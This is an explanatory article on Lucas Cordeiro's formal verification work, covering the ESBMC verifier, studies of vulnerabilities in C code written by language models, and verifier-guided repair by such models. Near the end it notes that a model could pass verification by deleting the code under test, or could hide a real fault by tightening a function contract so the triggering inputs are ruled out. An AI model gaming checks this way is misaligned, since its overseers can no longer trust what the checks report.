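# Lucas Cordeiro on formal verification as a route to trustworthy AI

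## Who is Lucas Cordeiro, and what does he mean by trustworthy software and AI?

Lucas Cordeiro is a professor of computer science at the University of Manchester. He works on formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to show that a program or model meets a stated requirement, or to find a case where it does not. Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, whereas a verifier reasons about whole ranges of inputs at once. Cordeiro leads the development of ESBMC, an open-source verifier that dates from 2009 and initially worked on C programs.

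In recent years Cordeiro has turned to software that AI language models help write. He and his co-authors argue that such programs need formal checking before anyone relies on them, and that language models and verifiers should work together. They also acknowledge that verification becomes much harder as programs and neural networks grow.

### From embedded software to ESBMC

Cordeiro came to verification from industry. On his home page, *Lucas Cordeiro*, he lists a total of five years as an engineer working on software at the phone maker Siemens/BenQ Mobile and at CTPIM/NXP Semiconductors. His papers from 2007 and 2008 are about ways to develop medical devices and embedded control software, which runs inside a device with tight hardware limits. According to his profile on the conference site Researchr, he taught at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil from 2009 to 2016 and received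 his doctorate from the University of Southampton in 2011.

ESBMC came out of that doctorate. According to *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool's history by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), Cordeiro built the first version under his supervisor Bernd Fischer, and João Marques-Silva of University College Dublin contributed expertise in solvers. Around 2008, checkers such as CBMC, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, translated a C program into propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false. A number becomes a row of bits, and an addition becomes a circuit. In his 2023 lecture *Exploring Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies*, Cordeiro says that adding two w-bit numbers takes w new variables and 6w clauses, so one 32-bit addition takes 192 clauses.

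ESBMC instead passes the problem to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. The formulas are smaller, although Cordeiro says in the same lecture that SMT solvers can be slower. The first version used CBMC's front end, the part that reads the source code, but the developers later replaced nearly all of it. ESBMC now has nine language front ends, including ones for Python, Rust and the smart-contract language Solidity, and can use six solvers.

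Cordeiro held a research post at Oxford and worked as an engineer at the software company Diffblue before moving to the University of Manchester, where he leads the Systems and Software Security group. Since June 2021 he has also directed the university's Arm Centre of Excellence, which is jointly funded by the university and the chip designer Arm. The centre gives Arm access to ESBMC and to researchers who know it, and provides Manchester with money and proprietary code to test its methods on.

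### Funders and VeriBee

Several of Cordeiro's funders can use his research directly. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, funded a project in 2023 and 2024 on repairing AI code with language models and verification. Intel funded work on firmware, and the Ethereum Foundation funded checks of the rules its blockchain uses to reach agreement. Dantas and colleagues trace at least £9.3 million and €4.98 million in public grants for projects that relied on ESBMC as a primary verification tool. Those sums include the full value of awards to large consortia, so Manchester's share is smaller.

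He also has a commercial interest. In 2025 Cordeiro founded VeriBee with Richard Allmendinger, a Manchester professor of applied AI, and Kaled Alshmrany, a computer scientist. Cordeiro is chief technology officer of the company, which sells FuSeBMC, a tool he and Alshmrany had worked on together. He also sits on the technical advisory board of Axiomise, a hardware-verification company.

FuSeBMC combines ESBMC's kind of reasoning with fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs. According to the University of Manchester, the tool first labels the places in a C program that it will try to reach. It then runs both engines briefly to find promising inputs and restarts them from those inputs.

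VeriBee has had little funding so far. In *Coding Success*, written before the company existed, Cordeiro and Alshmrany report £30,000 from the university's commercialisation arm for a prototype. Allmendinger, VeriBee's chief executive, said in an interview for IT Security Guru's *Next Gen Spotlights* (2026) that a local venture capital firm later provided £200,000. When asked why the product matters now, one reason Allmendinger gave was that AI-generated code is becoming commonplace.

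Cordeiro's scientific case is therefore also part of his company's sales pitch. He and his co-authors disclose this in the 2026 survey, calling the relationships "direct conflicts of interest" that readers should weigh when judging claims about ESBMC. They add that members of the ESBMC team or their institutions produced 26 of the survey's 107 sources. The annual Competition on Software Verification provides an outside measure of ESBMC, which came fourth overall among 30 verifiers in 2024.

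### Bounded model checking on a small program

The method at the core of ESBMC is bounded model checking. The tool searches all executions of a program up to a fixed depth, called the bound, for a violation of a property. A property is one precise requirement, such as "no write outside an array". Cordeiro, in *Building Trustworthy Software and AI Systems*, a lecture of 2024, takes his audience through the method with this program (the comments after the slashes are not his):

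```
int main() {
  int a[2], i, x;      // declarations
  if (x==0)
    a[i]=0;            // first branch
  else
    a[i+2]=1;          // second branch
  assert(a[i+1]==1);   // final check
}
```

The array `a` has two cells, `a[0]` and `a[1]`. The program never assigns a value to `i` or `x`, so the verifier must consider every possible value. The last line is an assertion, a condition that the programmer expects to hold at that point.

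ESBMC first unrolls the program, replacing each loop with copies of its body up to the bound. This program has no loop, so nothing changes here. Next the tool simplifies the result, for instance by removing code that no execution can reach, a step that Cordeiro's slides mark as "crucial" for keeping the formula small. It then gives a variable a fresh name each time its value changes, which turns a sequence of commands into a set of equations. These are the constraints C:

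```
g1 = (x1 == 0)
a1 = store(a0, i0, 0)
a2 = a0
a3 = store(a2, i0+2, 1)
a4 = if g1 then a1 else a3
```

The expression `store(a, i, v)` stands for the array `a` with the value `v` placed at position `i`. The array `a4` is what the program holds once the two branches have rejoined: `a1` if `x` was zero, and `a3` otherwise. Alongside C, ESBMC collects the properties P:

```
0 <= i0   < 2
0 <= i0+2 < 2
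0 <= i0+1 < 2
select(a4, i0+1) == 1
```

ESBMC generates the three range checks itself, one for each place where the program touches the array. The fourth line is the programmer's assertion, with `select` standing for reading a cell. A range check counts only if the program reaches the access in question. The check on `i0+2`, for example, matters only when `x` is not zero. (Without that proviso P could never hold, because the first two lines contradict each other.)

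The solver now looks for values that satisfy C ∧ ¬P (C and not P), which describe an execution of the program that violates a property. One such pair is x = 1 and i = 0. Because `x` is not zero, the program takes the second branch and writes to `a[2]`, which is outside the two-element array, so the check 0 ≤ 2 < 2 fails. ESBMC reports the values and the steps that lead to the violation as a counterexample. An ordinary test with the same inputs might miss the error, because the C language does not check array bounds while a program runs.

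A different fault occurs when x = 0 and i = 0. The program writes 0 to `a[0]`, which is allowed, and then asserts that `a[1]` contains 1. In an earlier talk, *Exploiting the SAT Revolution for Automated Software Verification and Synthesis*, Cordeiro gives the two rules a solver uses to reason about arrays. Reading the position just written returns the new value, and reading any other position returns whatever was there before. The program hasn't assigned a value to `a[1]`, so the solver can choose 0 for it, and the assertion fails.

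### What "no error found" means

If no values satisfy C ∧ ¬P, then no execution within the bound violates the properties in P. The search can still miss errors if the bound is too low for the program's loops. In an example from Cordeiro's 2023 lecture, a loop runs with `i` going from 0 to 5 and copies `i` into `j` each time, and the program then asserts that the two are equal. The assertion always fails, because the loop leaves `i` at 6 and `j` at 5. But the loop repeats six times, so a search that stops after five repetitions never reaches the assertion and misses the error.

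ESBMC can detect that it has stopped too early. After the last copy of the loop body, it inserts a check called the unwinding assertion, which fails if the loop could still continue. If this assertion and the properties being checked all hold, the bound covers every execution and ESBMC has fully proved those properties. This soon becomes impractical for large loops because they need too many copies. In his earlier talk, Cordeiro put the worst case for a loop controlled by a 32-bit integer at 4,294,967,295 copies.

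A proof method called k-induction can get around this by extending a bounded result to executions of any length. For increasing values of k, ESBMC looks for a counterexample within k repetitions, which is plain bounded model checking, and checks whether k repetitions already cover every execution. It also tries an inductive step, which checks whether a property that has held for k repetitions from an arbitrary starting state must also hold after the next one.

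Both talks illustrate the inductive step with a program that starts from any unsigned integer `x`, subtracts 1 while `x` is above zero, and asserts that `x` is zero at the end. Unrolling the loop completely could take billions of copies of the loop body. The inductive step gives `x` an arbitrary positive value, runs the loop body once, assumes that the loop has ended because `x` is no longer above zero, and checks whether `x` must then be zero. It must, because an unsigned number cannot be negative, so one repetition is enough to prove the assertion for all starting values.

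Most programs are harder to prove correct, because the step begins from arbitrary states, possibly including some that the real program never enters. An apparent violation in such a state blocks the proof even if the program is correct. A loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every repetition of the loop, helps by ruling out impossible states. ESBMC works out simple invariants from the range of values each variable can take, and Dantas and colleagues report that this raised the number of programs it could prove correct by up to 7 per cent. If ESBMC cannot settle the question within the time allowed, it returns "unknown".

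Even a proof that covers executions of every length establishes only the properties that someone chose to check. A system's specification is the full set of properties it is supposed to meet, and Dantas and colleagues warn that an incomplete specification gives "false assurance". For example, a payroll program may pass every check on arrays and arithmetic and still pay people the wrong amount if its specification doesn't define the right amount.

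### Safety, security and one reasoning system

Cordeiro usually begins his public case by telling audiences that poor software quality cost US companies $2.41 trillion in 2022, and that the accumulated cost of quick fixes that someone will have to redo had reached about $1.52 trillion. He opened his 2023 keynote, *An Exploration of Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair*, with these figures, and repeated them in the 2024 lecture and in the abstract of his January 2025 inaugural lecture (University of Manchester, *Inaugural Chair Lecture*, 2025). The figures show the scale of the problem but give little indication of how much of it a verifier could remove. The 2026 survey likewise lists comparable totals as context, not as measures of ESBMC's impact.

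His technical case rests on the idea that programming faults are often security holes. In his earlier talk, he shows a short C program that asks for a password and stores it in a four-character array without checking its length. On one common Linux set-up, an attacker who types 24 arbitrary characters followed by three particular ones gets past the "Access Denied" message without knowing the password. The extra characters overwrite the address where the program should resume, so it skips the check. This is the same kind of fault as the write to `a[2]`. In the same talk, Cordeiro cites a 2019 report that, by Microsoft's count, 70 per cent of security bugs come from memory-handling errors.

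"Safety" therefore has a narrow meaning in most of his work. The 2024 slides describe ESBMC as checking safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. Cordeiro uses "trustworthy" more broadly. In *Coding Success*, he describes trustworthy software and AI systems as having "reliability, availability, safety, resilience, and security". Engineers already expect these qualities of ordinary software, and he applies the same list to AI. The sources consulted do not cover his views on wider AI risk, such as models that pursue unintended goals.

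In his 2023 lecture, Cordeiro said his aim was a foundation for "secure software systems"; in 2024 he changed this to "trustworthy software and AI systems". He ended the 2024 lecture with a plan to pursue that aim through a single "automated reasoning system". It would take in source code, binary code and AI code, and look for faults by inspecting the code, analysing it without running it, and observing it as it runs. It would rate each vulnerability by severity, likelihood and the cost of fixing it, then find the faulty lines and repair them. He also wants its results to be explainable.

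He does not define "AI code" on that slide, but an earlier diagram in the lecture suggests one possible meaning. It shows converters that turn a trained neural network into a C program, which ESBMC can then check like any other. The inaugural lecture's abstract also promises work on "verifying and repairing neural network implementations".

Parts of the system already exist. ESBMC checks source code, and ESBMC-AI, which couples it to a language model, attempts repairs. Support for binary code is further off, as none of the nine front ends in the 2026 survey accepts compiled machine code.

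## Why does he say that code written by language models needs formal checking?

Cordeiro's case rests mainly on two papers he wrote with Norbert Tihanyi and others, in which they used ESBMC to check large collections of C programs written by language models. In *The FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2023) tested one model, GPT-3.5, and concluded that "one should exercise caution when considering its output for real-world projects". Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) were firmer in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, where they wrote of nine models that relying on them "without expert oversight in a production context is inadvisable".

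Neither conclusion requires formal verification. The second paper recommends risk assessment, validation and experienced engineers, and a team could provide all of these without a tool like ESBMC. The argument for formal checking in particular is that language models and tests each leave some things uncertain.

### Plausible code and untried inputs

A language model learns from existing code, including faulty code, and its training doesn't guarantee that the programs it writes are correct. Dantas and colleagues describe the output as "syntactically plausible", meaning it looks like a proper program and usually compiles. Testing can expose some faults, but only those triggered by the inputs someone tries.

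As a simple example, Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a C program that reads two numbers and adds them. The program gives the right answer for almost any pair a tester would choose. But a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that number typically produces −2,147,483,648. ESBMC treats both inputs as unknown, so it finds the overflow even if no one thought to test that case.

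When they asked for a version without security vulnerabilities, GPT-4 only added a check for input that isn't a number. They report that mentioning integer overflow in the prompt did not help either. This last example is less convincing, because the check they show would prevent the overflow if it ran before the addition.

### The two FormAI studies

For the 2023 study, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 112,000 C programs. Each prompt combined one of 200 tasks, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed", to keep the programs varied. The prompts asked for at least 50 lines of code that would compile, and did not mention security. The researchers kept only programs that compiled.

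ESBMC then checked the programs for standard faults such as arithmetic overflow, writing outside an array and misuse of pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. A program counted as vulnerable if ESBMC found a counterexample showing at least one such fault. ESBMC found 57,389 vulnerable programs, or 51.24 per cent of the collection. It could process only 106,138 of the programs, so the rate among those it checked was about 54 per cent.

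ESBMC unrolled each loop only once, stopped after 30 seconds and did not check whether a loop could have continued, so the researchers labelled the remaining programs "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k" rather than safe. In a trial on 1,000 programs, adding k-induction raised the number found vulnerable from 519 to 581 but took almost five times as long.

The 2024 study used k-induction, set no limit on loop repetitions and allowed 500 seconds per program. Nine models wrote 331,000 programs, and 310,531 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The table gives results for the whole collection and for four of the models, including those with the lowest and highest rates of vulnerable programs.

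| Model | Violation found | No violation, check complete | Undecided | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 51.30% | 12.36% | 31.78% | 4.56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.14% | 4.23% | 36.77% | 1.86% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.07% | 7.29% | 26.09% | 1.55% |
| Gemma-7B | 67.01% | 11.62% | 16.30% | 5.07% |
| All nine models | 62.07% | 8.27% | 26.99% | 2.67% |

The overall 62.07 per cent is a minimum, since some of the undecided programs probably contain violations too.

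The ranking of models depends on the measure. GPT-4o-mini had the fewest violations per line of code, but also the largest share of undecided programs. Tihanyi and colleagues call the differences between models minor and name no winner. (The 2026 survey describes the rates as varying substantially across models and prompting strategies, but the 2024 study used the same neutral prompt template throughout.)

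ESBMC found 765,366 violations, an average of 3.97 per vulnerable program. The most common, at 38 per cent, was following a null pointer, which points to no valid object. Another 28 per cent involved `scanf`, a standard C function for reading input, and just under 10 per cent involved other invalid pointers.

### How serious are the faults?

A counterexample shows that a fault can occur, but an attacker may have no way to exploit it. The FormAI programs are short, averaging 86 lines in the second study, and each is self-contained. In a larger application, other code might block the dangerous input before it reaches the faulty line.

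The `scanf` category includes faults of very different severity. In the program that adds two numbers, each call reads a whole number into an integer variable. The 2023 paper describes the fault in these calls as integer overflow, whereas the 2024 paper classes it as a buffer overflow, the kind of fault that lets an attacker overwrite nearby memory. These calls cannot write past the end of the variable, although a number that is too large leaves an unpredictable value there. Using `scanf` to read text of unlimited length into a fixed-size array is far more dangerous. The published totals combine all 214,255 `scanf` violations, so they don't show how many are of the milder kind.

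The verifier can also be wrong. In 2023 the researchers said that their method ruled out false positives, but in 2024 they claimed only that it minimised them. The second collection of programs also exposed 17 bugs in ESBMC, and its developers had fixed 13 of them by the time of publication.

### Is human code any safer?

Neither FormAI study included human solutions to the same tasks, so neither can show that language models write worse code than people. Dantas and colleagues themselves describe the defects as "qualitatively similar to those found in human-written code".

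*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between code written by language models and code written by people. Its benchmark, VULBENCH-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 competitive-programming tasks. Three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the other 1,695. The researchers checked the programs using several methods, including ESBMC and sanitizers (tools that detect memory and arithmetic faults while a program runs).

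The sanitizers found a fault in 9.3 per cent of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6 per cent of the human ones. Some of that gap could be because the AI programs failed more tests in general. After adjusting for this and for many programs solving the same task, AI programs still had 2.15 times the odds of a fault (95 per cent confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

ESBMC, by contrast, reported violations in a larger share of the human programs (60.1 per cent) than of the AI ones (56.9 per cent), counting only programs on which it reached a verdict. The AI figure is close to the FormAI rates, but because the human figure is similar, it no longer suggests a problem peculiar to AI. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that a high ESBMC rate "says little about AI-specific risk".

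They treat the ESBMC comparison with caution for two reasons. It reached a verdict on only 39.9 per cent of all programs, and on a much larger share of the human ones than of the AI ones. It also allowed every possible input, including values that the task ruled out. One AI program failed its check only when the number of items was −2,147,483,648. (In ordinary C++ the program would stop with an error before reaching the faulty line, because it first tries to create a list of that length.)

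The sanitizers have the opposite weakness, since they detect only faults that occur on the test inputs. They missed 1,160 programs that ESBMC flagged, though many of ESBMC's counterexamples for these may depend on inputs that the tasks exclude. ESBMC failed to flag 537 programs in which the sanitizers detected a fault. It reached no verdict on 438 of them and passed the other 99. In one of the 99, a counter overflowed after more than two billion repetitions of a loop, but ESBMC had checked only ten.

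Of the programs that passed every test they ran, 14 of the 764 written by AI and 27 of the 748 written by people still triggered a sanitizer. A program can therefore give correct answers and still contain a memory or arithmetic fault, whoever wrote it. The lower rate for AI programs does not show that AI code is safer, because only 19 per cent of them passed all their tests, against 75 per cent of human ones, so those that passed are a more select group.

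Human programmers don't supply proofs with their code either, so the argument that AI code lacks guarantees applies to all code. For its first decade, ESBMC checked code written by people. The sanitizer results are a reason to be more careful with AI code, at least from these three models, but sanitizers are not a form of formal verification.

### What volume and speed add

Language models also increase the amount of code to check. GPT-3.5-turbo produced the 112,000 programs of the first FormAI study within 24 hours, for about $200. The researchers estimated that checking them, with a limit of 30 seconds per program, could take up to 1.2 days on a 32-core workstation. The second study used a longer limit, and its worst case was almost ten days on a machine running 192 checks at once.

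People would be slower still. The first collection runs to more than 8.8 million lines, and the researchers ruled out labelling it by hand. A team that accepts code at anything like this rate cannot rely on an engineer to read every line closely. This already appears to be a problem in industry. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports on a study that found verification "has not kept pace with that shift".

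The volume of code that language models write is a strong argument for automatic checking, but not for formal verification in particular, because sanitizers are also automatic and need no proof. Mahmud and colleagues recommend running sanitizers routinely and saving bounded model checking for safety-critical code, where a fault on an untried input could do the most harm. This gives formal verification a narrower role than checking everything a language model writes, but it fits the reasoning about untried inputs well.

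### Security prompts and newer models

The FormAI prompts did not ask for secure code, but *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) suggests that asking for it makes only a small difference. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 prompts for security-sensitive tasks such as allocating memory and storing passwords. Their tool found at least one vulnerability in 55.8 per cent of the 3,500 resulting code samples, with rates from 48.4 to 62.4 per cent by model. In a smaller experiment with 50 prompts and five models, explicit security instructions lowered the rate only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent.

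Only 1,055 of the samples, about 30 per cent, had a fault backed by an SMT solver. The other flagged samples matched a suspicious pattern in the code. Even the solver-backed findings prove less than an ESBMC counterexample. Typically, a program reserves memory for `n` four-byte integers without checking the size of `n`, and the tool uses the solver to check whether `n × 4` can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic. It can overflow if `n` is 1,073,741,825, for example. The product then wraps around to 4, and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion integers.

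The solver can pick any `n`, so its answer doesn't show that `n` could get that large in the full program. Most current desktop and server systems also calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where this value causes no overflow. But Blain and Noiseux reproduced six of seven selected faults in test programs built for the purpose, so some of the findings are clearly real.

They go further than Cordeiro and his co-authors by calling for mandatory formal verification when reviewing AI code for memory-sensitive or security-critical uses. They also founded the company whose tool labelled the samples, and their study has no human baseline.

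One of their experiments suggests a simpler first check, which is to have models review their own code. When given their own faulty code, the models identified 70 of the 89 faults that a solver had confirmed. The test included no clean programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

ESBMC largely cannot detect some other faults. The security company Veracode (2025) tested more than 100 models in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript and found that 45 per cent of code samples introduced a serious web vulnerability. According to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code*, 86 per cent of samples failed to defend against cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Tihanyi and colleagues note that bounded model checkers generally cannot detect this kind of flaw, because they would need a mathematical model of how a browser interprets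 code. Veracode's result supports checking AI code before using it, but a team would need other tools to find these flaws.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Blain and Noiseux expect their findings to carry over to more capable models, but they left that test for future work. The FormAI studies and VULBENCH-CPP also evaluated only the first version of the code a model produced, whereas a coding agent can run its program, read the errors and revise the code before handing it over. A fair test of current models would compare such agents with human programmers on the same realistic projects, and would restrict the verifier to inputs that can actually occur.

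## How does he propose to combine language models with verification?

In Cordeiro's work with his co-authors, a language model proposes something and a verifier accepts or rejects it. Dantas and colleagues call the two "complementary rather than competing". The verifier ESBMC can find a fault in a program but cannot write a repair. A model can write one quickly but cannot guarantee that it works, so ESBMC checks it.

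How well this protects the user depends on what the model proposes. If it proposes a false loop invariant, ESBMC rejects it and only time is lost. A bad repair can pass if it breaks something ESBMC does not check. A bad specification is even harder to catch, because ESBMC checks the code against it.

### How ESBMC-AI repairs a program

ESBMC-AI, in development since 2023, applies the idea to faulty C programs. In *A New Era in Software Security*, a paper from the 2025 AST software-testing conference, Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues show why they do not rely on the model to check code. They gave GPT-3.5 a program that cubes 77 to get 456,533 and then squares the result. The correct square is 208,422,380,089. The model's reply gave a slightly higher number and stated that it fits in a 32-bit integer, whose maximum is about 2.1 billion. ESBMC reported the overflow, and with that report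 in its prompt, the model switched to a larger integer type.

A small buffer overflow shows the whole loop. Suppose a program receives text from a network and then marks the end of the text with a zero:

```
char buffer[80];
int n = recv(sock, buffer, 80, 0);  // n = number of bytes received
buffer[n] = '\0';                   // mark the end of the text
```

The cells run from `buffer[0]` to `buffer[79]`. If 80 bytes arrive, `n` is 80 and the last line writes to `buffer[80]`, just past the end. ESBMC reports that the program violates the property `n < 80` and gives the line number and the values that lead to the violation.

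ESBMC-AI then builds a prompt from the source code, the violated property, the counterexample and the stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the faulty line. Experts wrote a separate prompt template for each type of fault, because a general request to fix the code produced much less accurate repairs. The model returns a new version of the program, and ESBMC checks it.

Changing both 80s to 81 doesn't fix the bug, because 81 bytes can then arrive and the last line can write to `buffer[81]`. ESBMC again reports a violation, this time of `n < 81`. The listing above is only an illustration, but Tihanyi and colleagues print the same two messages, first with 80 and then with 81, from a real failed repair. They found that GPT-4, Gemini Pro and other models often tried to add one in this way.

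ESBMC-AI can send the new counterexample back to the model for another attempt. One working repair accepts at most 79 bytes and writes the zero only if `n` is between 0 and 79. The lower limit matters because `recv` returns −1 when it fails. The loop ends when ESBMC finds no violation or the attempts run out.

### Repair results

Tihanyi and colleagues ran ESBMC on 50,000 programs from the FormAI collection and found violations in 31,801 of them. The repair rates come from a sample of only 1,337 programs, because people had to compare each repair with the original. GPT-4o had one attempt at repairing each program.

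| Fault | Programs | Repaired | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 95.60% |
| Buffer overflow on `fscanf` (reading a file) | 241 | 220 | 91.29% |
| Buffer overflow on `scanf` (reading input) | 175 | 160 | 90.40% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86.47% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80.35% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 70.27% |
| Forgotten memory | 187 | 91 | 48.66% |
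| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41.03% |

Together these come to 1,044 repairs, or 78 per cent. (The counts for `scanf` and addition give 91.4 and 71.2 per cent, slightly above the published rates.)

Lower-bound faults were easy to repair because the program usually just needed to check that some input had arrived. Upper-bound faults required the model to calculate a size. Memory faults often reappeared on another line after a repair, and some involved files that the prompt left out. Addition overflows could lead to a new overflow later in the same calculation, but a second attempt raised the success rate for these faults to 88 per cent.

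Models repaired about 31 to 37 per cent of the faults without the verifier's output and 80 to 90 per cent with it. This is the best evidence for giving counterexamples to the model. However, Tihanyi and colleagues do not describe the sample they used for the comparison, and stronger models may need less help.

Later summaries have overstated these results. Dantas and colleagues give a success rate of "up to 80 %" for buffer overflows and pointer faults, and in one passage apply it to all 50,000 programs. ESBMC classified that many, but the hand-checked repairs cover only 1,337. *A New Era in Software Security*, the earlier 2023 version of the paper by Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues, has a similar mismatch, since its abstract gives 50,000 programs and its list of contributions gives "over 1,000". The survey by Dantas and colleagues also gives a rate of about 41 per cent for deadlocks and data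 races, which are faults in programs that do several things at once. The 2025 paper has no such category, and its 41 per cent is for upper array bounds.

Cordeiro's 2024 slides report a much lower repair rate, 35.5 per cent of 1,000 programs. The 2025 paper does not mention this result, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. The choice of easier fault types explains little of it, because the rate across all eight types is still 78 per cent. An older model, a different mix of programs or a stricter definition of "repaired" could explain more. The 35.5 per cent figure also falls within the range for models working without ESBMC's output, but that may be a coincidence.

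### What a passing repair leaves open

In these experiments, ESBMC-AI ran ESBMC for at most ten seconds so programmers could get feedback while working. As in the first FormAI study, ESBMC unrolled each loop once, so it could miss faults that appear only on later repetitions.

A repair can also pass and still change what the program does. In the example above, a model could satisfy ESBMC by deleting both the line that receives the text and the line that marks its end. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a passing repair guarantees only the property that ESBMC checked.

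In the 2025 study, at least three people with software-engineering experience reviewed each repair, and they found that all 160 passing repairs for `scanf` preserved the program's behaviour. Tihanyi and colleagues also suggest two automatic warning signs: large changes in the length of the code and in its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through a program. For `fscanf` faults, the average complexity rose from 4.61 to 5.62, about what one added "if" would cause. These signs are crude, since changing a plus to a minus doesn't affect the code's length or complexity.

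Dantas and colleagues contrast ESBMC-AI with tools that accept a repair once it passes a set of tests. The two kinds of check catch different mistakes, so a team that already has tests could run both.

### Suggesting loop invariants

Loop invariants suit this division of labour better, because ESBMC can check both that a suggested invariant holds and that it is strong enough to prove the assertion. Checking an invariant is often much easier than finding one, which can be very hard.

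Pirzada, Reger, Bhayat and Cordeiro presented a first version at the ASE conference in 2024. According to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025), their method replaces loops with suggested invariants instead of unrolling them. ESBMC could then verify some programs that the rival tools SeaHorn and VeriAbs could not.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into VerIbmc. It uses models that a company can run on its own machines, so it never has to send its source code elsewhere. In their example program, `x` starts at 1 and `y` can start at any value. While `x` is at most 10, a loop sets `y` to 10 minus `x` and then adds 1 to `x`. After the loop, the program asserts that `y` is below 10.

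VerIbmc first runs ESBMC on the unmodified program. If ESBMC cannot decide, VerIbmc generates simple comparisons between the variables and constants, at most 60 in this case, and ESBMC keeps the ones it can prove. Here it proves that `x` is always at least 1, but that does not constrain `y`.

VerIbmc queries the language model only at this point. In the example, the model returns the condition that `y` is 0 and that either `x` is 1 or `x + y` is 11. ESBMC rejects the whole condition because `y` can start with any value, so the first part is wrong. VerIbmc then splits the condition in two, and ESBMC proves the second part. When the loop ends, `x` is at least 11, so `x + y` must be 11 and `y` cannot be more than 0, which proves the assertion.

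With GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model tested, VerIbmc solved 431 of 499 programs. ESBMC's own k-induction solved 145, and CPAchecker, the best of the conventional tools, solved 282. Most of VerIbmc's success came from the model's suggestions, since it still solved 428 programs when it skipped the simple comparisons and accepted suggestions only in full. Using the comparisons and accepting parts of suggestions helped weaker models more, raising the total for Llama-3.1-8B from 307 to 342.

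The tests have important limits. Most of the programs have a single loop and integer variables, and all are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The evaluation also treated integers as unlimited in size to match rival tools, so it did not check for overflow. A proof that ignores overflow may not hold for the C program when it runs. Pirzada and colleagues say VerIbmc can check for overflow when configured to do so.

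They also found that adding ESBMC's counterexamples to the prompt did not improve the results and often made them worse, particularly with smaller models. Short lists of the statements that ESBMC had proved, refuted or left undecided worked better. Counterexamples therefore do not help in every task, although they do in ESBMC-AI.

### Turning written requirements into properties

In SpecVerify, a project with the defence company Lockheed Martin, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates written requirements into properties, and ESBMC checks whether the system satisfies them. Dantas and colleagues report that SpecVerify achieved 46.5 per cent accuracy on nine cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They report that this accuracy was comparable to that of NASA's tool CoCoSim, and that SpecVerify produced fewer false alarms.

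Suppose a pump is required to stop if the tank is full or the lid is open. If the model writes down only the requirement about the tank, ESBMC may correctly prove that it holds even though the pump keeps running with the lid open.

Dantas and colleagues describe SpecVerify's result as an "initial feasibility demonstration". They note that nine systems from one industrial setting is a small sample, and that a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Before anyone relies on such a system, they want larger tests, separate results for each type of requirement, and human review of the model's specifications. They expect progress on completeness to draw on the lists of requirement types in existing safety standards.

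A person can also write the main property and have the model fill in the steps. *ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with contracts, which state what a function needs when a program calls it and what it guarantees when it returns. The model proposes the contracts, and ESBMC checks that each function meets its contract and that the contracts together imply the main property. A function fails its check if its contract guarantees more than the function does, and the main proof fails if the contracts guarantee too little. ConVer succeeded on 82 to 96 per cent of 45 simple programs, depending on the model, but on only two or three of six programs from a parser for security certificates.

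A person can still choose the wrong main property. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026), on contracts in ESBMC, includes a safeguard against this. Its case studies all pass, which on its own is "indistinguishable from a study that checks nothing", so the researchers supply scripts that deliberately change one thing in each set-up and raise an error if ESBMC still accepts it. These scripts can expose a check that is too weak, but only for the kinds of change that someone thought to try.

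### Agents that run the verifier

In the systems so far, people fixed the order of the steps in advance. An agent is a model that chooses and runs tools over several steps, so it can also decide how to use the verifier. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Cordeiro co-authored, states the principle as "agents propose, solvers verify". In the paper's system, BMC-Agent, agents write a contract for each function, choose which faults to look for and set the bounds. A bounded model checker then does the checking, usually CBMC, with ESBMC as an alternative.

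In one of their examples, a function reads four bytes from a given address. The agent first proposes a contract requiring that the address not be null. The model checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable there. No caller in the program passes such an address, so the agent tightens the contract to require four readable bytes, and the function then passes the check.

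This means an agent could hide a real fault by ruling out the inputs that trigger it. BMC-Agent therefore has a solver check whether any known caller could break the new condition. In tests on VibeOS, a small operating system written with substantial help from AI, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposed changes over 611 rounds of refinement. This check does not cover callers outside the program, which may still pass a bad address.

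On 29 Linux driver programs, each with a known error, BMC-Agent raised the number of errors ESBMC found from 10 to 15 and the number CBMC found from 10 to 18. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that the researchers wrote from BMC-Agent's findings. These merged fixes are especially strong evidence because the maintainers reviewed them independently. The system still needs human judgement, as people confirmed 21 of the 43 possible faults it reported on VibeOS.

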